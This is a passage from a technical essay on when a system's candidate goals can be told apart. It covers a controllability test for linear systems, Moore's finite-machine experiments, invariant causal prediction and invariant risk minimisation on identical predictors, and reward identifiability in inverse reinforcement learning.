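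We can still say how such a block would behave. In Newton's mechanics, a block with twice the usual gravitational mass for its inertial mass would fall with twice the usual acceleration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the moon's effect on the tides. There may be no physically possible way to change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides by another route. If we moved the moon with another massive object, for example, that object would pull on the sea as well. But we can still use Newton's theory to calculate what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed. We can therefore conceive of an intervention that no one will ever carry out, whereas we cannot even conceive of changing an object's temperature in Celsius without changing it in kelvin.

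Limits of equipment are less permanent. In a nerve cell, the voltage across the membrane affects how easily charged atoms flow through its channels, and this flow changes the voltage. This made it hard to isolate the effect of the voltage. Around 1950, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a new device, the voltage clamp, to hold the voltage at a level they chose, whatever the channels did. Woodward uses their experiments to show that the voltage and the flow through the channels can be set independently. The obstacle had been the lack of a way to hold one of them fixed, rather than a law of nature that tied them together completely.

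If nobody can set a variable, it may be enough to change the information a system receives about it. Gong and Zhu (2019), in *Info Intervention*, consider a person's age, which no experimenter can change. They propose changing the information sent onward instead, for example by asking what the person's income would be if the employer were told they were 32. The lamp on the thermostat's sensor works in the same way. This method can separate a quantity from a report of it, but not two quantities that reach the system through the same report.

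Sending false information is also sometimes harmful. Suppose economists want to know whether a central bank is trying to stabilise the prices people pay or the official price index. The statistics office could find out by publishing a false index for two years and watching whether the bank follows the index or the actual prices. The test is technically easy, but no responsible government would allow it, because it could cause the bank to set the wrong interest rates for a whole country, and some people would lose their jobs or savings.

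Finally, a case that would separate the goals may exist and be easy to set up once found, but finding it may take more computation than anyone can carry out.

### An exact test for linear systems

For one large class of systems, we can calculate whether a separating intervention exists. Engineers often describe a system by a list of n numbers, called its state x, and a rule that gives the next state:

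x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

The matrix A describes how the state x changes without input, u is the list of applied inputs, and B describes how those inputs affect the state. The system is linear, so doubling every input doubles the response, and the effects of separate inputs add up. Suppose both candidate targets are weighted sums of the numbers in the state, written c1·x and c2·x, where c1 and c2 are the lists of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

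The system starts with every number in the state at zero. After one step the state is B·u(0), after two it is AB·u(0) + B·u(1), and after three it is A²B·u(0) + AB·u(1) + B·u(2). Every reachable state is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. We can stop at A^(n−1)B because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, higher powers of A are weighted sums of the lower ones and so add no new directions.

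The two targets differ by (c1 − c2)·x. They coincide on everything reachable from rest if and only if (c1 − c2) is orthogonal to every column of

[B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B]

"Orthogonal" means the product is zero. If the product is zero for every column, it is zero for every weighted sum of columns, and so for every reachable state. If it is not zero for some column of A^kB, applying one unit of the corresponding input and then waiting k steps separates the goals.

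For the thermostat, let the state be (T, b). Here T is the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside, and b is the sensor's bias, the number of degrees by which it reads too high. Suppose the room keeps 90% of its extra warmth from one step to the next, the bias stays as it is, and one unit of heating warms the room by one degree. Then:

A = diag(0.9, 1), B = (1, 0), AB = (0.9, 0)

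The candidate goals are the temperature, T, and the reading, T + b. Their weights are c1 = (1, 0) and c2 = (1, 1), so c1 − c2 = (0, −1). Its product with B is 0·1 + (−1)·0 = 0, and its product with AB is 0·0.9 + (−1)·0 = 0. Someone who controls only the heater therefore cannot separate the two goals, no matter how long or in what pattern they run it.

Adding a lamp that heats the sensor directly gives B a second column, (0, 1), whose product with (0, −1) is −1. The pair is now separable, and one unit of lamp heat makes the sensor read one degree too high.

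The heater alone can also separate the pair if the room's temperature affects the sensor's bias. Suppose each extra degree of warmth in the room adds 0.1 degrees to the bias at the next step. B is still (1, 0), so the first product is still zero, but AB is now (0.9, 0.1) and the second product is −0.1. Heating the room and waiting one step therefore produces a small gap between reading and temperature. If the effect were 0.0001, the pair would still be separable by this test, but producing a one-degree gap in a single step would take 10,000 units of heat, which is practically impossible.

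The test covers only differences that the listed inputs can produce from rest. If the sensor left the factory reading two degrees too high, the two targets differ before any input is applied. A sensor that drifts with age might also separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a natural process can count as an intervention if it has the right causal features, and that scientists often call such cases natural experiments.

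Writing out the inputs also removes an ambiguity like the one in the cholesterol example. We could describe the thermostat equally well by its temperature and reading instead of its temperature and bias. "Raise only the temperature by one degree" could then mean keeping the bias fixed, so that the reading rises too and the candidates are not separated, or keeping the reading fixed, which requires the bias to fall by one degree and does separate them. *Green and grue causal variables* starts from an earlier result by Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, and examines how far the possibility of intervening helps us choose between them in linear models. The orthogonality test gives the same answer under either description. With temperature and reading as the state, B becomes (1, 1), AB becomes (0.9, 0.9) and c1 − c2 becomes (1, −1), so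 both products are still zero.

### Can anyone know that a pair is inseparable?

The calculation for the thermostat is certain only if A and B are right. The zero in B means the heater has no direct effect on the sensor's bias, but no measurement can show that an effect is exactly zero. The mathematician Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that an experimenter who knows nothing about the inside of a system is in a worse position.

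Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input determines the machine's next state, which may be the same as the current one, and each state produces an output. The experimenter can choose inputs and watch outputs but cannot see the states. Two machines are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs makes their outputs differ.

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a distinguishable machine that would have given exactly the same results. If the experiment uses 1,000 inputs, for example, we can design a second machine that copies the first for those 1,000 inputs and behaves differently afterwards. The second machine needs extra states to count the inputs.

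Moore proved that if two machines have at most n states each and are distinguishable, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will distinguish them. An experimenter who knows this limit on the number of states and can restart the machine as often as necessary can therefore try every sequence of that length. Without restarts, Moore's corresponding result requires a machine that can get from any of its states to any other, because otherwise an early input could make part of its behaviour permanently inaccessible. He also described a four-state machine whose states are all distinguishable from each other, but whose starting state no single experiment can determine, because whichever input the experimenter tries first destroys information that a different first input would have revealed.

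This applies to candidate goals if we connect a bell that rings whenever the two candidates take different values. The system and the bell together form one machine, and the pair is inseparable if no sequence of inputs makes the bell ring. If the machine has n states, any reachable state can be reached in at most n − 1 inputs, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. With two possible inputs and ten states, there are 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine inputs, and if the bell stays silent throughout all of them, it will never ring. If the experimenter doesn't know an upper limit on the number of states, the bell could still ring on the next input, however long it has been silent.

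Even with a limit on the number of states, the experiment soon becomes too long. For 50 states there are about 563 trillion sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take almost 18 years. A thermostat chip with two bytes of memory has 65,536 states, and the number of sequences to try has almost 20,000 digits. But someone who has the chip's complete design can follow the two possible transitions from each state, which takes at most 131,072 steps. Inseparability is therefore much easier to establish by knowing how a system works than by experimenting on it from outside. The limit on the number of states also has to come from such knowledge, because Moore's first result shows that no finite experiment could establish it.

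### Do verdicts of inseparability expire?

Knowledge of how things work can be wrong or incomplete. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin (1991) used this fact to attack the idea that scientific theories have permanently indistinguishable rivals. Two theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same observable consequences. Laudan and Leplin argued that no one can draw up a final list of a theory's observable consequences, because what people can observe changes with their instruments. A theory also usually predicts something observable only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about how the instruments work, and scientists keep revising these. A judgement that two theories are equivalent therefore depends on the state of science at the time, and later work can overturn it.

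The argument carries over to candidate goals, but a verdict that two candidates are inseparable can be "overturned" in two senses. The voltage clamp gave experimenters a new ability, so anyone who had said that earlier equipment could not hold the voltage steady had still been right. But if an engineer uses the first version of the thermostat calculation and later discovers that warm air affects the sensor, the engineer's verdict was wrong from the start, because the heater could have separated the candidates all along. The definition of an inseparable pair names a party and its means, so a correct verdict stays correct for that party, but it may not hold for everyone who comes later.

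A change in background assumptions can also undo an apparent separation. Marken's first comparison seemed to separate distance control from angle control, but it no longer did once he allowed for the limits of eyesight.

New instruments cannot overturn a verdict of impossibility that rests on definitions, so no future thermometer will separate Celsius from kelvin. Verdicts that rest on physical laws are less secure, but some have survived a great deal of testing. Newton used pendulums to compare gravitational and inertial mass to about one part in a thousand. The MICROSCOPE satellite, whose final results appeared in 2022, compared them to about one part in a thousand trillion and still found no difference. Despite this trillionfold improvement, no one has found a block that would be sorted differently by gravitational mass than by inertial mass. Past examples of pairs that were eventually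 separated are therefore a poor guide to how often separation happens, partly because those pairs attract more attention than the ones that remain unseparated.

In 1993 the philosopher André Kukla gave another reply, arguing that even if equivalence is always relative to the instruments and assumptions of a certain time, a theory will still have rivals that agree with it about everything observable at that time. New instruments may eliminate some of these rivals, but others will take their place. The construction in the first section supports this claim for candidate goals, because it produces a new rival for any reachable set that leaves out at least one situation. Laudan and Leplin are right that a particular pair may become separable later. But the prospect of a future test doesn't help someone who has to decide today which goal a system has, because nothing yet indicates which candidate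 the test will favour.

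## What do invariance methods return when two candidates never come apart?

Statisticians developed invariance methods for a common situation, in which researchers have records of a system's choices from several places or periods but cannot run new experiments. The methods look for predictors whose relation to a response stays the same across environments, and treat those predictors as causes. Researchers don't have to plan the differences between environments or even know what they are, so the methods can sometimes identify a cause that no experimenter could isolate. But if two candidate goals had the same value in every recorded environment, one method returns nothing, another returns the pair, and others make an arbitrary choice that looks like a finding.

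### Choices as responses

A researcher looking for a goal in this way uses the system's choices as the response and the features of its options as the predictors. For the mice that chose between sweetened and plain water, the response, Y, is how strongly a mouse prefers a bottle to plain water, and the predictors could be the bottle's sweetness, calories and cap colour. If mice want sweetness, their preference should rise with sweetness by the same amount in every laboratory. The relation between preference and cap colour will probably vary between laboratories. If one laboratory puts blue caps on its sweetest bottles and another puts them on its least sweet, mice will seem to like blue caps in the first and avoid them in the second.

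In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) use this approach to imitate experts such as skilled drivers. They assume that some features of what a driver sees, such as the road, cause the driver's actions, that others, such as the scenery, do not, and that only the non-causal features differ between environments. Their method tries to learn the causal features and discard the rest. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) apply the idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's behaviour the reward it maximises. They treat differences between experts' demonstrations as if they came from interventions on the process that produces the demonstrations, and look for a reward that fits all the experts.

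Invariance methods assume that the environment affects choices only through the predictors. This assumption would fail if, for example, the mice in one laboratory were hungrier than those in the others and their preference therefore rose faster with calories, even though all the mice had the same goal. When the assumption holds, the true causes have a stable relation to the response, as the economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised in 1943. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, points out that inferring causes from a stable relation is harder. A feature that is not a cause can also have a stable relation to the response if no recorded environment has disturbed it.

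### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a cautious way to make the reverse inference, called invariant causal prediction. It takes every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, and tests whether the response has the same relation to that subset in all environments. In the linear version, this means checking that the regression weights and the spread of the errors do not change. The method keeps every subset that the test does not reject and reports only the predictors that all of these subsets share:

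Ŝ = the intersection of all subsets S that the test does not reject

If S\* is the set of true causes and α is the test's error rate, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α

S\* is one of the subsets, and its relation to the response is stable, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test keeps S\*, the intersection contains nothing outside S\*. With α at 5%, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that everything on the reported list is a cause. The list may still leave out some or all of the causes.

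Peters and colleagues illustrate the method with experiments that disabled single genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed the test. But at any given activity of another gene, YPL273W, the activity of YMR321C did not differ significantly between the two kinds of data, so the subset containing only YPL273W passed. The method will report YPL273W as a cause unless some subset without it also passes.

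Now suppose the mouse researchers had sugar but no sucralose. Each bottle's sweetness, X1, and calories, X2, would depend only on how much sugar it contains, so on a common scale X2 = X1 in every bottle. Suppose also that the mice care only about sweetness, with Y = 2·X1 + noise, and that some laboratories use more sugar than others.

| Subset of predictors | Relation to preference | Test result |
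|---|---|---|
| None | Average preference differs between laboratories | Rejected |
| Sweetness | Y = 2·X1 + noise everywhere | Kept |
| Calories | Y = 2·X2 + noise everywhere | Kept |
| Both | Y = w1·X1 + w2·X2 + noise everywhere, for any weights that add up to 2 | Kept |

The subsets {X1} and {X2} share no elements, so the method returns the empty set. In practice, the software may fail on the last subset, because one of the tests Peters and colleagues propose has to invert a matrix that has no inverse when two columns are identical. Leaving that subset out would not change the answer.

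An empty result can also arise because the environments were so similar that the empty subset passed. Peters and colleagues report the empty set when every subset fails too, which can happen if, for example, an important cause is missing from the data. To tell which happened, a researcher has to look at the list of accepted subsets as well as their intersection.

### Reporting the pair

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, ran into this problem in United Nations data on fertility rates. They had nine possible predictors, including infant mortality and under-five mortality, and used six continents as environments. Three subsets of the predictors passed at α = 0.1. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality along with various economic and social measures. The intersection of the three subsets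 was empty, even though each included one of the two mortality rates. The two rates are hard to tell apart partly because under-five deaths include infant deaths.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report defining sets. A defining set shares at least one member with every accepted subset, and no smaller set inside it does. The set of true causes is accepted with probability at least 1 − α, so a defining set contains at least one cause with at least that probability. In the fertility data, infant and under-five mortality formed one of seven defining sets. In the sugar example, the only defining set is {sweetness, calories}, so the researcher can report that the mice want at least one of the two. But if the empty subset is accepted, there is no defining set, because no set can share a member with the empty set.

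Sometimes it is enough to know that at least one of two candidates is a cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues used their accepted models to predict the effect of changing child mortality in Nigeria from its 1993 figures. When they changed only one of the two mortality rates, not all the models predicted an effect on fertility. When they changed both, all the models predicted that lower mortality would lower fertility. They also left out each continent in turn and predicted how fertility had changed in its countries between 1973 and 2008. Their 80% intervals contained the real change 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a standard prediction method that used all nine variables. This supports using the models for prediction, but interpreting them causally still requires that a country's continent affects fertility only through the nine variables, and they call such choices debatable.

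In *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, Li and Goeman (2026) generalise "at least one" to a minimum number of causes for any group of predictors. All these minimums hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The method can establish that a group contains at least one cause only when every subset of the predictors outside the group fails the test. For sweetness alone the minimum is 0, because {calories} passes. For sweetness and calories together it is 1, because the only subset outside the pair is the empty set, which fails.

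In one simulation, which Li and Goeman describe as relatively extreme, eight of ten predictors were causes. With α at 20%, the original method found only one. The new bounds correctly showed that a particular group of four predictors contained at least three causes.

They also describe a way to get longer lists by allowing a small expected share of false entries. This does not solve the problem in the sugar example. If mice want only one of the two features, a list with both is half wrong, so a method that keeps the expected false share below 10% can list both at most 20% of the time.

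### Learning features instead of choosing them

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful predictors, which is hard to supply for data such as photographs. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, learns features from the raw data. It searches for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment.

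In their numerical example, X1 affects Y, and Y affects X2. For the mice, X1 could be sweetness, Y preference, and X2 how much weight the bottle loses as the mouse drinks. The random variation in X1 and in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best regression weights for predicting Y are then:

| Predictors | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
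| X2 only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 for X1, 0.91 for X2 | 0.05 for X1, 0.95 for X2 |

Only the rule based on X1 alone stays the same. A program that pools the data and minimises its error will rely mostly on X2, and will fail if the bottles start to leak. Invariant causal prediction does not work here either, because it requires the unexplained variation in Y to stay the same, and that variation has doubled. Invariant risk minimisation allows it to change.

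In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues minimise the total error plus a penalty. For the penalty, they imagine multiplying all the predictions in each environment by a number k, and calculate how fast the average squared error changes as k moves away from 1. If no rescaling would improve the predictions, this rate is zero. The penalty is the sum of the squared rates over all environments.

With sweetness and calories, a linear rule predicts w1·X1 + w2·X2. Since X2 = X1, this is the same as s·X1, where s = w1 + w2. If m is the average of X1² in an environment and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

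average squared error = (2 − s)²·m + σ²

penalty = [2·s·(2 − s)·m]²

Both depend only on the sum of the weights. When s = 2, the error is as small as it can be and the penalty is zero, in every environment and for every way of splitting the 2 between sweetness and calories. The splits disagree only about bottles that the laboratories did not have:

| Weight on sweetness | Weight on calories | Prediction for sugar water (sweetness 3, calories 3) | Prediction for sucralose water (sweetness 3, calories 0) |
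|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 6 | 15 |

The program still has to return some pair of weights. If it uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the total fastest, it changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at 0.5 and 0.5 and reaches a sum of 2 ends at 1 and 1, while one that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 ends at 1.4 and 0.6. The reported importance of sweetness therefore depends on the starting weights, which have nothing to do with the mice.

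### Ridge and lasso

Statisticians often break such ties by penalising large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. Among splits that add up to 2, this sum is smallest at 1 and 1. A weak ridge penalty therefore gives almost exactly equal weights, whether the mice wanted sweetness, calories or both.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours rules that use few predictors. It rules out weights of 5 and −3, whose absolute values add up to 8, but the penalty is the same for 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2, which all add up to 2. A common fitting algorithm starts with all weights at zero and adjusts one column at a time. It gives all the weight to whichever column comes first in the table, so moving the calorie column to the front would reverse the conclusion.

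Changing units has a similar effect. If the researcher records calories in units ten times smaller, every number in that column becomes ten times larger, so a smaller weight on it has the same effect on the prediction. Ridge regression then attributes about 99% of the prediction to calories, and the lasso attributes all of it. Analysts usually prevent this by rescaling all columns to the same spread, which just restores the tie.

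Combining methods can hide an arbitrary choice between identical predictors. Trying every subset takes a long time when there are many predictors, so Peters and colleagues suggest shortening the list first, for example with the lasso. If the lasso drops calories because of the column order, invariant causal prediction never tests {calories} and reports sweetness as a cause at the 5% level. The guarantee for this two-step procedure requires that the first step very probably keeps all the true causes, and there is no way to know that it has kept them when the columns are identical.

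### How many environments, and of what kind

With only one environment, invariant causal prediction returns the empty set, apart from occasional errors. Peters and colleagues prove that it can find all the causes in linear models with normally distributed noise if, for each predictor, some environment shifts that predictor alone. In some causal structures, a single intervention on the right predictor is enough, even if the researcher doesn't know which predictor it was. Separating sweetness from calories would require shifting one alone, which nobody can do with sugar.

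With unlimited data, adding environments never removes a predictor from the set of causes the method can identify. But a new environment can enlarge that set only if it rules out a subset the method had accepted. In a laboratory that has only sugar, {sweetness} and {calories} give the same predictions, so the method accepts both or rejects both, and adding more such laboratories cannot separate them.

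Arjovsky and colleagues also state conditions for their method in the linear case. If the data have d dimensions and the learned features have r, there must be more than d − r + d/r environments. With ten dimensions, this means more than seven environments for five features and more than thirteen for two. The environments must also differ enough. Each one yields a list of d numbers, calculated from how the predictors vary together, and these lists must span more than d − r dimensions. For sweetness and calories, d = 2 and r = 1, so the lists must span more than one dimension. But the two columns are equal, so the two numbers in each list are too, and all the lists lie along one line however many laboratories take part.

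Splitting one large dataset at random does not help, because the parts all follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to create two training environments that differ in a useful way. The label to predict matched the digit 75% of the time in both, but it matched the digit's colour 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. This difference is evidence that colour is unreliable. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as the digit and predicted the label more accurately.

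*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that an unreliable feature can look stable when there are too few environments, even if those environments differ. Suppose that in one laboratory a bottle's cap colour is a good predictor of whether mice prefer it and its position is useless, while in another the reverse is true. A score that adds colour and position can be equally informative in both. A rule that uses this score as well as sweetness predicts better than sweetness alone, so invariant risk minimisation will select it. In a third laboratory, where neither colour nor position predicts preference, that rule would no longer be the best one. The paper proves that, in its linear model, the method reliably finds the right rule only if there are more environments than unreliable features, and a photograph may contain thousands of such features.

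*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes another criticism, that the penalty used in practice enforces a weaker notion of invariance than the one that motivates the method. The method can therefore fail even when the environments are representative. Better penalties and more environments may solve both problems, but they won't separate sweetness from calories in bottles of sugar water.

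### Swapping the columns

A simple argument shows that no cleverer method could do better. Let D be the table of data, with a column for each predictor, and let swap(D) be the same table with the sweetness and calorie columns exchanged. A method f ignores labels if exchanging two columns does nothing except exchange them in its answer:

f(swap(D)) = swap(f(D))

If the two columns are identical, then swap(D) = D, because exchanging them leaves every number where it was. Therefore

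f(D) = swap(f(D))

A method that makes no random choices can return both sweetness and calories, neither, or "at least one of the two", but never sweetness alone. This holds for any number of environments, any amount of data, and both linear and nonlinear methods, including neural networks. A method that makes random choices must return sweetness alone exactly as often as calories alone, so if it always names just one of them and only one is the goal, it will be wrong half the time.

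Methods that use labels can name one candidate, for example by always choosing the column that comes first alphabetically, but they then lose the guarantee of invariant causal prediction. The data would look the same whether calories or sweetness were the only cause, so a method with that guarantee can list each with probability at most α. With α at 5%, it must leave both off the list in at least 90% of samples, as invariant causal prediction does by returning the empty set.

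A researcher needs information from outside the table to choose between identical columns. Jakobsen's *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) makes the more general point that causal conclusions from observational data always rest on assumptions that the data cannot refute. For example, a researcher might assume that mice can have only natural properties as goals and that sweetness is more natural than calories, but the table cannot support either assumption.

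Measurement error can make two identical quantities produce different columns of data. Suppose the mice actually want calories, and the laboratory knows each bottle's sweetness exactly but measures its calories with some random error. The error weakens the relation between measured calories and preference. If the error has variance 0.25, the regression weight on measured calories is 1.6 in a laboratory where the true values have variance 1, and about 1.88 where they have variance 4. With enough data, {measured calories} fails the test, while {sweetness} has a weight of 2 everywhere and passes. The method then returns sweetness as a cause, although the mice want calories, because sweetness was measured more accurately. Formally, this does not break the guarantee, because the true cause, actual calories, was not among the predictors.

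### Who writes the list of features?

In the frog's pond, the data columns for "fly" and "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly" are identical. If a researcher lists only "fly" as a candidate, invariant causal prediction can report it as a cause of the frog's snapping. If the researcher lists only the longer description, the method will report that with the same confidence. If the researcher lists both, it returns neither. Every target has rivals that agree with it in all reachable situations, so whenever the method returns a single candidate, adding a rival to the list would make it return nothing. We can therefore conclude from a single-candidate answer only that the researcher listed one member of an inseparable group.

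Banning features with an "or" in them would not help much. Suppose the researcher lists "fly" and "pellet" separately. The pond has no pellets, so the pellet column is all zeros. {Fly} and {fly, pellet} pass and {pellet} fails, so the method reports "fly". This answer is correct, but the frog snaps at flies under both candidates. The method does not determine whether pellets also matter, because no weight on a column of zeros would change any prediction.

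Another researcher could use one word for "fly or pellet" and another for "pellet". This vocabulary carries the same information as the original, since a fly is whatever fits the first word but not the second. Given data from the same pond, the method would then return "fly or pellet". The researcher's choice of vocabulary, made before looking at any data, determines which of the two descriptions the method returns.

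Methods that learn their own features leave this decision to the learning program. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this can fail badly when the program may learn features of any shape. They construct a rule that uses only the reliable features in the regions where nearly all the training data lie, and uses both reliable and unreliable features everywhere else. The rule is gerrymandered, much like the thermostat goal with a clause about the far side of the Moon. It agrees with the ideal rule on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it relies on the unreliable features for nearly every case, and it can be wrong almost every time if their relation to the response has reversed there. The training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible environments to rule out such a construction,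 and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary methods would then work just as well.

### Almost identical candidates

Real candidates often differ slightly. Suppose the bottles contain traces of other ingredients, so calories are X2 = X1 + δ, where the small gap δ varies independently of sweetness and has variance d. The researcher wants to know whether preference is 2·X1 + noise or 2·X2 + noise. Because 2·X2 = 2·X1 + 2·δ, the question is whether δ has a weight of 0 or 2.

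With n observations and noise of variance σ², the standard error of the estimated weight is about σ/√(n·d). For a test at the 5% level to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 2 if it is there, 2 must be about 2.8 standard errors. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power.) Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.8²·σ²/(2²·d) = 1.96·σ²/d

The 1.96 in this formula is a coincidence, and would change if the weight were not 2. For σ² = 1, the researcher needs:

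| Variance of the gap, d | Typical size of the gap | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 196 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 19,600 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,960,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

A gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many observations. With much less data, invariant causal prediction will usually keep both {sweetness} and {calories} and return the empty set, as it does for identical columns. Li and Goeman note that the method tends to find few or no causes when causes correlate strongly with other predictors.

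Enlarging the gap, where possible, is far more efficient than collecting more of the same data. The formula suggests that two bottles with a gap of 1 are as informative as 19,600 with a typical gap of 0.01 (in practice it takes a few more than two, because the formula treats σ as known). A large archive's whole value of d may also come from a handful of unusual records. It is worth finding and checking those records, because a typing error in one could decide which goal the mice appear to have.

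### The cost of searching

Even when the data determine the answer, finding it can take a lot of computation, because the method searches over subsets of the predictors, and thirty predictors have more than a billion subsets. Peters and colleagues note that the search can stop as soon as the accepted subsets have no predictor in common, because the result is then empty. A pair like sweetness and calories often ends the search quickly in this way. Confirming a non-empty result may require testing every subset.

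Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that this difficulty goes beyond any one method. They show that, for two environments and a linear model, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset of predictors has the same non-zero regression weights in both environments. A fast general method for deciding this would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof turns any instance of 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a pair of environments that have such a subset exactly when the instance has a solution.

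The result holds even if the researcher knows exactly how all the variables vary together, so more data would not help. It also holds when the environments differ enough to identify the true causes. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can be both fast and reliable on every such problem.

This result covers the worst case, and many real problems may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a faster method that works under extra conditions. It penalises each predictor according to how much the predictions that use it vary between environments, and a setting limits how many predictors it considers in combination. But they assume that no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others, which excludes identical columns. If someone ran the method on sweetness and calories anyway, both would receive the same penalty, so the method could not separate them any better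 than the lasso does.

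## How much of a goal can behaviour across many environments reveal?

An invariance method works from existing records, so it cannot separate sweetness from calories if every bottle contained sugar. An observer who knows an environment's rules and can choose the next environment may do better. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's reward from its behaviour, usually assumes that the observer knows these rules. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find rewards that engineers could use to build capable artificial agents.

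The usual model has a fixed number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment's rules give the probability of each possible next state. The agent gets a reward R(s) for arriving in state s. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, such as 0.8. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average. A candidate goal is a list of rewards, one for each state.

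### Why one environment is not enough

Ng and Russell showed that the rewards consistent with an optimal policy in a known environment are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. In every state, the agent's chosen action must lead to at least as much discounted reward as each alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these inequalities, because it makes all actions equally good. In general, infinitely many other rewards also satisfy them.

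Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. It might be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations fit the same policy.

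Moving the walls can separate them. Suppose that in a new layout x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. Then y must be rewarding. Because x is seven steps farther away, if γ is 0.8, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's.

Many methods avoid the need for a second layout by adding a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell, for instance, preferred a reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. The chosen reward then depends partly on the rule, as with ridge and lasso. Amin and Singh instead asked how much of the ambiguity an experimenter could remove by watching the same agent in several environments.

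### Units and experiments

Some of the ambiguity will always remain. Doubling every reward doubles the total for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every total, which makes no difference either. (This assumes that the agent can't end the process early. If it could, a bonus for each step would give it a reason to continue.) For any positive α and any c, the rewards R and

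αR + c

therefore make the same policies optimal in every environment. Amin and Singh call such rewards behaviourally equivalent, and regard them as the same incentives in different units. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, are equivalent. They prove that when rewards depend only on the state, no other pairs are equivalent, so rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1 leaves exactly one representative of each group.

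They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability. The term also covers the case of an agent with no preferences, which could behave in any way at all. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains when the environments tried so far don't distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The reward on square y was an example.

An experimenter who can choose any rules for moving between states can remove experimental unidentifiability to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the agent stay or switch to the other state in the pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar search finds the worst state.

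The procedure then measures every other state against the best and worst states. In state s, the agent can stay for certain or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. If it is indifferent when p is 0.3, the reward of s is 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. One environment can contain a separate gamble for every state, so each new environment halves the range in which every state's p can lie. For 100 states, the experimenter needs about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest to within 0.01. For d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments grows no faster than the logarithm of d/ε, written O(log(d/ε)).

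### Building mazes

Real experimenters have a limited set of environments, and they can learn no more than they would by trying all of them. Amin and Singh therefore also studied how to choose environments from a fixed set. Their greedy method picks the environment that would rule out the most remaining rewards if the agent's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible. They prove that this method needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out almost as much.

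Tests of the method used simulated mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where the experimenter could add or remove walls but not make the agent jump across the maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the other 94 had none. The experimenter saw the agent's full policy in each maze, and the error was the largest difference between any square's estimated and true reward.

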